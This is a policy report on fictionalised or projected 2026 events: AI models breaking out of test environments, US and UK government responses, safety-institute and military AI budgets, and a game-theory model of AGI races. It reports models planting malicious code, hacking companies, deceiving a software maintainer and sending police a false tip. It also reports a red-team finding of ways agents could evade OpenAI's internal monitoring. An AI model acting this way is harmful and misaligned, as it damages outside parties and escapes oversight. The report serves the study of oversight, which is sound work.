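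Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository. Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the configuration was only partly to blame, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

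Britain's safety institute, UK AISI, also had an accident. In a test that July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted, but Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

UK AISI then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how well they would behave outside one.

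On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. One model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

The known damage from the break-ins was small, and most people would have heard about them only in the news. They were what AI safety advocates call warning shots, and several happened within a few months of each other.

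### Who investigated

The companies mostly investigated themselves. Some of what they published was unflattering, and Anthropic did more than blame its configuration mistake. But a company's own inquiry is unlikely to focus on its executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

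OpenAI did let outsiders test one of its defences, the system that monitored its internal agents. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spent three weeks trying to defeat it. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October, describes several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. It also reports that when the testing began OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

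This is good evidence that outside inspection works, since the inspectors found a serious gap and the company closed it. It is weaker evidence of what would happen at a company that didn't want to be inspected, because METR and Redwood had deep access only with OpenAI's agreement, and neither has any legal power.

CAISI had published nothing since June, so if it examined any of the break-ins, the public did not learn its conclusions. Criminal law was also of little help, because the main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and it would be difficult to show that anyone at these companies intended their models to break in.

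### The companies' pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed frontier training without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

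Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Basu, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

These were the most concrete acts of restraint in the episode. No government ordered them, and they were short. The NRC's licensing pause after Three Mile Island lasted ten months and applied to every utility, so waiting did not put any utility behind the others. OpenAI's second pause lasted eleven days, and its competitors could keep working. A company in that position has a strong reason to restart as soon as it can defend doing so, and OpenAI itself decided when the problem was fixed.

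### An accident investigator

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued since the 2010s for a National Algorithms Safety Board, an AI equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The break-ins are the kind of incident such a board would investigate.

The transport board investigates civil aircraft accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It can subpoena evidence and publishes its findings, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Its conclusions about the cause of an accident cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes companies more willing to co-operate. Congress took it out of the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely.

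In 2026, models at several companies got out of their test environments within weeks of each other. An AI board with the access to investigate at all the companies might have used the first escape to warn the others. The nuclear industry missed a similar warning at Davis-Besse in 1977.

A new board would face two serious difficulties. It might find that the evidence it needs was never kept, because AI companies decide for themselves what to log, whereas regulations require aircraft to carry flight recorders. It would also investigate only after an accident. That has worked well in aviation, where each crash is terrible but limited, but it would be a poor main defence against an AI accident too large to learn from.

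The United States tried something similar for hacking in 2022, when the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board inside the Department of Homeland Security. The board had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies, but in 2024 it published a harsh account of how Microsoft had let Chinese spies into American officials' e-mail. The Trump administration dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were studying Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A president can abolish a board created by executive order, so Congress would need to establish an AI investigator by statute.

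The FRONTIER Act instead relies on independent verifiers to check developers. How much verifiers restrain a company depends on who chooses them and what happens after a bad result. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) describes one version, in which governments would license private regulators, every developer would have to buy the services of one, and a regulator that went easy on its customers would lose its licence. Developers would still be tempted to shop for the most lenient regulator, so some public office would have to know enough about AI to notice the leniency. Like INPO, the verifiers would need the backing of a public regulator.

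### What six companies promised

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Later White House statements list xAI under Musk's company SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

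The fullest account of the text is by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether people fix the problems they find
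- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The first layer includes making sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, and was clearly written with the summer's incidents in mind. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Deutscher notes that they had already adopted several of the practices.

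The accord creates no legal requirements, though it mentions that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president said the same day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

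Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September. According to the White House, it replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the legal definition stayed the same. The order did not give the accord legal force.

The four layers closely resemble how publicly traded American companies control their accounts. The comparison is useful because Congress made that system much stricter in 2002, after auditors failed to stop accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

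| | The AI accord | Accounts of listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | The companies, meeting together | An accounting board that the securities regulator recognises |
| Outside auditor | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Who receives the auditor's opinion | A committee of the company's board | The company and the public |
| Who inspects the auditors | Nobody | A public oversight board |
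| Penalty for false statements | None in the accord | Fines, and prison for executives |

The accord copies the parts of this system that operate inside the company but almost none of those that operate outside it. AI auditing is also a much younger profession than accounting. An accountant can check a company's records against its bank statements, but nobody has an equally settled way to establish that a model will not misbehave.

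An existing law might make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has often done so when a company broke its own published privacy policy. It might treat a broken safety pledge the same way. The FTC would probably have to show that the pledge had misled customers about something that mattered to them, and its chairman, whom the president can now fire, would have to want to bring the case.

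Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who had helped to shorten the government's review of new models in June, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei's description seems more accurate, if anything follows the accord. Voluntary promises can also lapse. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, from November, reports that critics of Anthropic cited its February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

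### A task force under the intelligence director

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its stated purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not said what powers it would have.

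Early reports differed on who was in charge. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, as its two heads. By the time the group met, Clayton was the chair and Ferguson was one of three vice-chairs. The other two vice-chairs were Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Other members include the vice-president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks. The group answers to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

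The task force's four leaders are two security officials, one regulator and one manager of the civil service. None of them runs an agency whose main work is testing AI models. Clayton, the subject of *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), is an unusual spy chief, a corporate lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, in Trump's first term. The intelligence director's office is also weaker than its title suggests, so appointing Clayton was not the same as putting the NSA in charge.

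The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has 120 days from that date, until 12 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the members commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability".

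The official study of whether developers can control their models addresses the problem more directly than the June order, which dealt only with cyber abilities and with models nearing release. Most of the break-ins happened during testing, and some models cause problems before there is any release to review.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The leaders told the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They already had an example, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so it is unclear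 what the government would do to a company that reported late.

A reporting system would improve safety if companies use it. Aviation and nuclear power learned a great deal from reports of minor failures. Choosing Michael to build it is odd, because the Pentagon is also one of the most eager customers for these models, and June's NSPM-11 still required it to adopt the best ones without delay. Its weapons planners may see a report that a model broke out as evidence that the model is worth acquiring.

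On 6 November the Justice Department also set up a task force. Its job is to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*), but nobody had manipulated the models that broke out that summer.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the task force two months later, on 3 December. Reuters reported the deadlines, drawing on a White House statement, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee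 review their compliance by the same date.

The deadlines make failure visible, which gives companies that care about their reputations some reason to meet them. But most of the deadlines are for setting things up. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet every deadline by the end of January without an auditor having examined a single model.

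### A request to stop research

The meeting also covered cryptography. On 30 November Anthropic had published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One described a new attack, but a panel of cryptographers judged that it did not break the American standards, and NIST said it remained confident in them. Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about unpublished weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The White House said on 3 December that such discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

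The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team co-ordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

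The NSA had a reasonable motive, since banks, hospitals and governments take years to replace their cryptography, and publishing a weakness before then would help thieves. But the agency's job also includes breaking codes. The reported request would have let research continue where the NSA could follow it and stopped it elsewhere, restraining everyone except the state. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

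The accord has a precedent in the NSA's response to academic research on codes. The agency was worried about this research in the late 1970s, and by 1981 it had obtained a voluntary arrangement under which cryptographers could send it papers before publication. Academic cryptography still flourished. In December 2026 the agency again had to request voluntary cooperation. The government had found a legal power in June to stop Anthropic from serving foreign customers, but so far it has not publicly used a legal power to stop a company from doing mathematical research.

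### China

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Those standards would presumably cover testing, the stage at which the American models escaped. Also in November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

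China also starts with more legal power. Since 2023 its internet regulator has been able to require a security assessment before a company offers the public a chatbot that might influence opinion. But those rules mainly protect the party's control over information, and a regulator skilled at censoring chatbots may know little about containing agents. There is also some reason to doubt that China would legislate faster. The Chinese cabinet's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a general AI law, but its 2025 plan did not. And China joined the rest of the G20 in endorsing non-binding, American-backed principles that advise against creating new regulatory agencies.

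### More duties, no new powers

A defender of the American response can point to changes since July. Six companies have accepted safety duties with deadlines, and the president's science advisers are studying whether developers can control their models. The government also wants early notice of accidents. An intelligence chief leads the work, but that official has a regulator's background. The defender could add that a government seeking only military advantage would not have asked for board committees and auditors.

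However, no public body gained the power to demand logs, delay tests or impose fines. By the measures used for the other cases, this comes close to the outcome in which neither side gains, except that the security side got the better seats on the task force. I know of no reason to think officials planned this. Unlike Carter in 1979, they had no regulator to hand the problem to, and they did not want to create one.

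The harm was also too small and too technical to force them to act. Nobody had to evacuate a city, and an intrusion into a computer network looks like a security problem even when no enemy is involved, so it was natural to call security officials. The companies also had a remedy ready in auditors and board committees, which were familiar, cheap, available within weeks, and acceptable to an administration that disliked regulation.

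Stronger measures could still follow. Congress raised the NRC's fines more than a year after Three Mile Island, and the Democrats who take over both houses in January may want more than a pledge. The task force's report is due in February. If it recommends requiring companies to report accidents, the system ready to receive those reports will be the one Michael is building at the Pentagon.

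## Budgets after the 2026 events: safety institutes and military AI in the United States and Britain

The June order gave the NSA the job of deciding which AI models to examine early, and in September six companies promised to hire auditors. Neither step came with public money. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed regular budgets for the fiscal year that began on 1 October, and CAISI probably had less to spend than in April. The Pentagon was seeking a very large increase for autonomous weapons, but it had planned the increase before Anthropic announced Mythos. It is too early to tell from these budgets which side gained from the shocks of 2026, but their funding was already unequal beforehand.

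### What CAISI has to spend

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. According to IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the centre to have much more, Congress provided up to $10 million. The other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps agencies replace old computer systems. The loan was made before the centre was named CAISI, and its stated purpose was narrower than the centre's present work.

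Congress required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research, according to the instructions that came with the appropriation, which Federal Budget IQ quotes. Of that, "up to" $10 million could go to CAISI, the part of NIST that tests the most advanced models.

The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Since October a stopgap law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, has kept agencies funded at roughly the previous year's rate. It expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Unless CAISI saved part of the loan or NIST has found other money for it, CAISI's funding has fallen by about a third since the spring.

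That matters mostly for staffing. CAISI has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, so it probably employs a few dozen people. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year per technical employee, based on a salary of $195,200 (the top of the normal federal scale) plus benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing.

### Attempts to raise it

The White House had already asked for more in its budget request for fiscal 2027, which would raise CAISI's funding to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), and pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST. (*NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives $28 million, apparently because it counts a routine adjustment of about $1 million.) CAISI was an exception, since the same request would cut NIST's overall budget by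 more than half. Much of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had inserted, but NIST would lose 28 per cent even with those projects excluded.

About $5 million of the increase was for researching and publishing evaluations of advanced models. Two months after the request went to Congress, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing them.

IFP notes that officials prepared this request before Mythos, so it can't be a response to the shock. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in April, members of the House asked for more money for NIST's AI work. If they drafted the letter before the announcement, it can't be a response either. Two bills are clearer responses.

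The larger is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated as a draft on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI in each of the fiscal years 2027 to 2029. CAISI could also charge fees to the auditors it licensed and to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and spend the fees without further approval from Congress. The NRC has long recovered most of its costs from the companies it licenses, and an agency with such an income is harder to weaken by cutting its budget.

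The draft would also let the commerce secretary pay technical experts as much as the vice-president earns, and entitle CAISI's director to take part in any White House process on AI policy. But the whole section, including CAISI's legal existence, would lapse three years after enactment. Unlike the 2001 expiry dates, which applied to surveillance powers, this one would apply to the body that does the checking.

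The House Science Committee unanimously approved the smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in June. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, Roll Call reported. According to Transformer, the obstacle was a procedural rule that stops bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Brian Babin, who chairs the Science Committee, supported a higher figure and promised to work with the bill's sponsors to get one. As it stands, the bill, which is Congress's main one on CAISI, would authorise $7 million a year less than the president had requested.

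An authorised sum still needs a separate appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, proposes $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI as one of several fields to support, but gives no figure for CAISI.

| Measure | Money for CAISI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Law, extended by the stopgap |
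| President's fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | Request only |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year | Approved in committee |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, plus fees | Discussion draft |
| Senate fiscal 2027 proposal | No separate figure in the summary | Committee draft |

Only the first row is law, but the administration could have given CAISI more money without waiting for the others to become law. IFP estimates that about 70 per cent of NIST's main research account, worth some $1.1 billion, is flexible, and the Commerce Department has another fund for one-time needs. Moving 1 or 2 per cent of the flexible money would have doubled CAISI's appropriation, so its small budget after Mythos was partly the choice of the department's leaders.

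The Senate draft is more definite about another part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would get $414.2 million. The bureau administers export controls, which were used to take Fable 5 off the market in June. Its funding would be about fifteen times what the president requested for the office that tests models.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request included a separate section for autonomy for the first time, totaling $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $0.7 billion for underwater craft, $0.2 billion for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion for software to make the machines work together. Only about $0.2 billion was for AI and automation technology itself.

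So most of what people quote as military AI spending goes to engines, hulls and airframes. Human operators steer some of the aircraft from the ground, and those aircraft may contain very little AI. But the total also omits much of the AI used outside vehicles, such as programs for sorting intelligence or planning supplies, which agencies can fund from ordinary operating budgets.

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54.6 billion for a single organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received roughly $225 million the year before. Nearly all of the request was to be funded through reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, rather than through the regular defence bill. Subtracting the previous year's figure for autonomous systems across the armed services from this request would be misleading, because the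 request covers only one group's budget.

Neither request can be compared with a House or Senate total, because Congress does not appropriate money for AI as a separate category. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft of 15 November, divides money by service and type of expense, starting with $56 billion for Army pay. Spending on AI is scattered among hundreds of research and purchasing programmes, and analysts adding it up will disagree about what to count, such as a drone with an autopilot.

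When the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the draft, Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defence subcommittee, said that deterring America's adversaries was "a project bigger than one-time surges of cash". He appeared to be objecting to paying for weapons through reconciliation. Meanwhile the Pentagon, like CAISI, was funded by the stopgap law, and such laws usually bar it from starting new programmes.

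How many times larger the military side is depends almost entirely on what one counts:

| Military spending counted | Amount | Compared with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| AI and automation technology, 2026 request | $200 million | 13 times its $15 million |
| All autonomy, 2026 request | $13.4 billion | about 890 times its $15 million |
| Whole defence budget, 2026 proposal | $831 billion | about 55,000 times its $15 million |
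| Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027 request | $54.6 billion | about 2,000 times its requested $27 million |

The second row is probably the fairest comparison for 2026, though it includes a lot of spending on hardware. The last row suggests that the gap would more than double if Congress granted both requests in full, but the definitions differ too much to take that ratio literally.

Almost none of this can be a result of Mythos. The Pentagon was already planning its increase as it watched drones dominate the war in Ukraine and prepared for a possible war with China. Since April, CAISI has gained a bill in committee and a draft, and has apparently lost a loan. The armed forces were ordered to adopt AI faster and can begin doing so with money they already had.

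### Britain

By Transformer's count, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which fits UK AISI's published figure of £66 million a year, or a little under $90 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. That looks too high, because the figure is nearer $350 million if the comparison uses all British public spending, about £1.3 trillion. IFP may have used a narrower measure of the British budget. Even $350 million is more than twenty times what CAISI had.

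The British institute has used its funding to gain influence, though it has no legal power over companies. Its findings inform the work of regulators, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. These ties make it harder to call the institute a counterweight to the security agencies. It can presumably learn things from GCHQ that an outsider could not, and ministers are more likely to trust it with secrets, but its leaders may also come to see AI mainly in terms of hostile states and criminals.

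Like the American figures, the £66 million predates Mythos. In 2026 the institute gained its place in the Cabinet Office, which it kept after its own testing accident became public, but it did not gain the power to demand a model from a developer or delay a release.

Britain publishes no total for defence AI either. In the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems over the life of the parliament, and more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to link sensors with weapons. Spread over about five years, the first sum comes to some £800 million a year, around twelve times UK AISI's budget. The equivalent American ratio was about 890. Britain has a smaller arsenal to buy and a much better-funded institute. The comparison is rough because the British sums are multi-year promises and the Pentagon's was a one-year request,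 but the difference is large enough to remain after substantial correction.

### What the figures leave out

The NSA's budget is secret, and the published intelligence totals do not show spending on AI. The agency could hire a hundred people to test covered models under the June order without having to disclose it in any public document. Because the order relied on existing funds, the most important transfer of work after Mythos may never appear as an increase in any budget.

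Staff loans make budgets a less reliable measure of capacity on the civilian side. Other agencies can lend CAISI engineers without charge, and universities can lend it researchers under a federal exchange scheme. IFP mentions both as stopgaps. These loans let CAISI do more than its budget alone would allow, for as long as the lenders are willing. CAISI can also lend its own staff. The three officials reportedly moving from CAISI to the White House could stay on its payroll while working under someone else's direction.

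The companies pay for part of the testing too. Anthropic promised in June to supply staff and computing power for the government's tests, and developers normally give testers free access to their models. This saves public money but leaves CAISI dependent on the firms it examines. The armed forces benefit even more from private spending, because they buy models that AI companies have already paid to develop. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That maximum is a small fraction of what it costs to develop the most advanced models, but one contract, if fully used, would have paid for CAISI for thirteen years at its 2026 rate.

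The most serious objection to the ratios is that testing is much cheaper than building weapons, so a safety office doesn't need a comparable budget. IFP priced each task the administration has given CAISI and concluded that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one at least $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter. Most of that would go on people. IFP added only 8 per cent for computing, which seems low for an office that has to run the largest models repeatedly, but tripling that allowance would still leave the total near $100 million, too little to equip an air force with drones.

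### Growth rates or totals

CAISI looks fairly well treated if budgets are compared by growth. The president asked to increase its regular budget by about 145 per cent while seeking to cut most of NIST. But the percentage is large because the starting budget was tiny, and the increase itself, $16 million, is about what the Defense Department spends in ten minutes. Comparing totals misleads in the opposite direction, because the security side would have the larger total after every conceivable shock, including one that led a government to fund everything its safety institute had asked for.

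A better test is how much of an agency's assigned work its budget covers. IFP estimates that CAISI's present appropriation covers about an eighth of its work. The $20 million bill would cover about a quarter, the president's request about a third, and the $100 million draft all of it, though that draft would also add the licensing of auditors. IFP advocates for CAISI, and its estimates depend on guesses about how many people each task needs. But even if the estimates were wrong by half, the present budget would still be far too small.

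A defence ministry cannot similarly calculate how much spending on military AI would be enough, because the cost of staying ahead of a rival depends on what the rival spends. By contrast, a shock that moved a tenth of 1 per cent of the defence budget could pay for a fully equipped CAISI almost ten times over. Companies could still ignore the agency, as UK AISI's position shows, unless a statute gave it legal authority, which would cost very little.

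The fiscal 2028 budget will be the first that officials have written since Mythos. According to NIST's timetable, the Commerce Department sent its proposals to the White House in September, after the first break-ins had come to light. The president normally sends the finished request to Congress early in the new year. The amount requested for CAISI will be the earliest direct evidence of whether the events of 2026 changed what the administration is willing to fund.

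## Forecasts and models of the response to a larger AI shock

The AI shocks of 2026 did little physical harm, so they are a poor guide to how governments would respond to one that killed many people. The other evidence comes from game theory, crisis simulations, opinion surveys and the judgment of people who follow AI policy. Most of it suggests that a worse disaster would not produce restraint by itself. The response would depend heavily on whom governments blamed and whether they expected a rival to continue anyway.

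### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

The most formal argument comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model of two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. Each country can deploy first and become the leader, or hold back and become the follower. Five quantities matter:

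- V is the value of AGI if it works safely.
- p is the probability that it does.
- D is the cost of a disaster to each country if it does not.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying it.
- S is the follower's share of V. Tan puts it near zero, on the theory that the first country with AGI would dominate the other militarily and economically.

The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
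- Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The disaster term D is the same in both lines, because an uncontrolled AGI would harm both countries no matter which released it, so it cancels when a country compares the payoffs of the two roles. If S is below one half, leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)p).

Suppose V is 30, p is 80 per cent, D is 100, I is 10 and S is zero. The leader expects 24 − 20 − 10, or −6, and the follower expects −20. Both expect a loss, but the leader's is smaller, so each country hurries to deploy first. In a race, they deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, whereas a country with no rival would wait until it was worth at least 37.5, and a planner acting for both countries would wait until it was worth 62.5.

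If a warning shot convinces both countries that a disaster would mean a loss of 500, the leader expects −86 and the follower −100. Leading is still better by 14, as before, so neither country has gained a reason to leave the race, although it is now more obviously foolish. Tan calls the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and here it grows from 12.5–37.5 to 12.5–137.5.

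Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to avoid war. Its payoff for waiting is then about zero, and D stays in the calculation. This would explain why fear made Kennedy and Khrushchev more careful in 1962 but might not do the same for two AI powers.

### When holding back is worthwhile

The cancellation works only if the follower faces the same chance of disaster as the leader. If neither country deployed AGI, both would get zero, which is better than −6. Tan leaves this option out because the model starts with the race already under way and the rival about to deploy.

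But holding back might reduce the danger, because the rival might hold back too or deploy later, after more safety research. If either possibility cut the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 per cent, the follower would expect to lose 10 before the warning shot and 50 after it. Leading would then be better by 4 before the warning shot and worse by 36 afterwards, so the warning shot would change the decision from leading to holding back.

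The table shows the results of Tan's formulas for this case and several others. Each figure is the leader's payoff minus the follower's, so a positive number means that deploying first has the higher payoff.

| Change to the example | D = 100 | D = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 |
| Holding back halves the chance of disaster | 4 | −36 |
| Rival's AGI is 5 points less likely to be safe | 19 | 39 |
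| Rival's AGI is 5 points more likely to be safe | 9 | −11 |
| Leader pays a penalty of 100 if its AGI is unsafe | −6 | −6 |
| Each side's AGI has a 30 per cent chance of being safe | −1 | −1 |

The model predicts that a country will accelerate if it thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, because a bigger potential disaster makes it more urgent to get there first. Tan points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work in roughly this way. The model also implies, though Tan does not pursue this, that a country that thought its own AGI was the more dangerous would slow down after a warning shot. An accident in a Chinese laboratory might therefore speed up American work, while an accident in an American laboratory might slow it if American leaders were willing to conclude that their own AGI was the more dangerous.

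The last row shows a weakness in how Tan treats warning shots. Tan assumes that governments would learn from them how harmful a disaster could be, but governments would probably learn more from an AI accident about how often these systems fail. The leader wins no prize if its system fails, so in the example both countries would hold back once they thought the chance of success was below one third.

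Governments could also change the payoffs deliberately. Tan suggests requiring developers to deposit money before they deploy, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be 2D, twice the loss each country would suffer in the disaster, to make the leader as cautious as a planner acting for both countries. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

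This would work best between companies in one country. No regulator can collect a deposit from both the United States and China, and a penalty on American companies alone would not change China's incentives. The scheme would also need a public body able to judge whether a system was safe. A warning shot might therefore slow a race by strengthening a safety institution, even if fear of the disaster had no direct effect.

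Sharing the prize would help too. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40 per cent of V would raise the point of deployment to the planner's 62.5. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, which suggests the follower might get a good deal even without a guarantee. Tan would probably answer that AGI would improve itself and pull away from its rivals, which past gaps between models can't disprove.

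Verification could make AI development safer or more dangerous. A country could take its time over safety if it saw that its rival was years from AGI, but it might deploy an unsafe system in desperation if it saw that the rival was about to build it. Tan therefore wants verification combined with a shared prize.

Other models give more hopeful results. Tan summarises one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from an AGI disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also concludes that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. The RAND prisoner's dilemma starts before the race, when each side can still choose restraint, whereas Tan's model starts when the rival is already going ahead.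 So the main disagreement is about what leaders would expect the other side to do, which can't be settled with algebra.

Tan's model also treats each country as a single player, so it can suggest whether a race would slow down but not whether the money would go to CAISI or the Pentagon.

### What a useful warning shot would need

A disaster would lead to restraint only if several conditions were met. It would have to happen while there was still time to act, and be sudden and harmful enough for ordinary people to notice. It would have to surprise them, since people get used to a slow series of slightly worse incidents. They would have to blame AI and oppose its development, rather than ask for more AI to protect them. Finally, somebody would need to have a workable response ready.

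This example compares two hypothetical disasters at the same water companies. In the first, an AI agent running the treatment plants cuts back on disinfectant to save money and switches off the alarms that would have warned the staff. Eighty people die over a weekend. In the second, a criminal gang uses a freely downloadable AI model to break into the plants and make the same changes, and eighty people die.

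| Condition | Accident | Attack |
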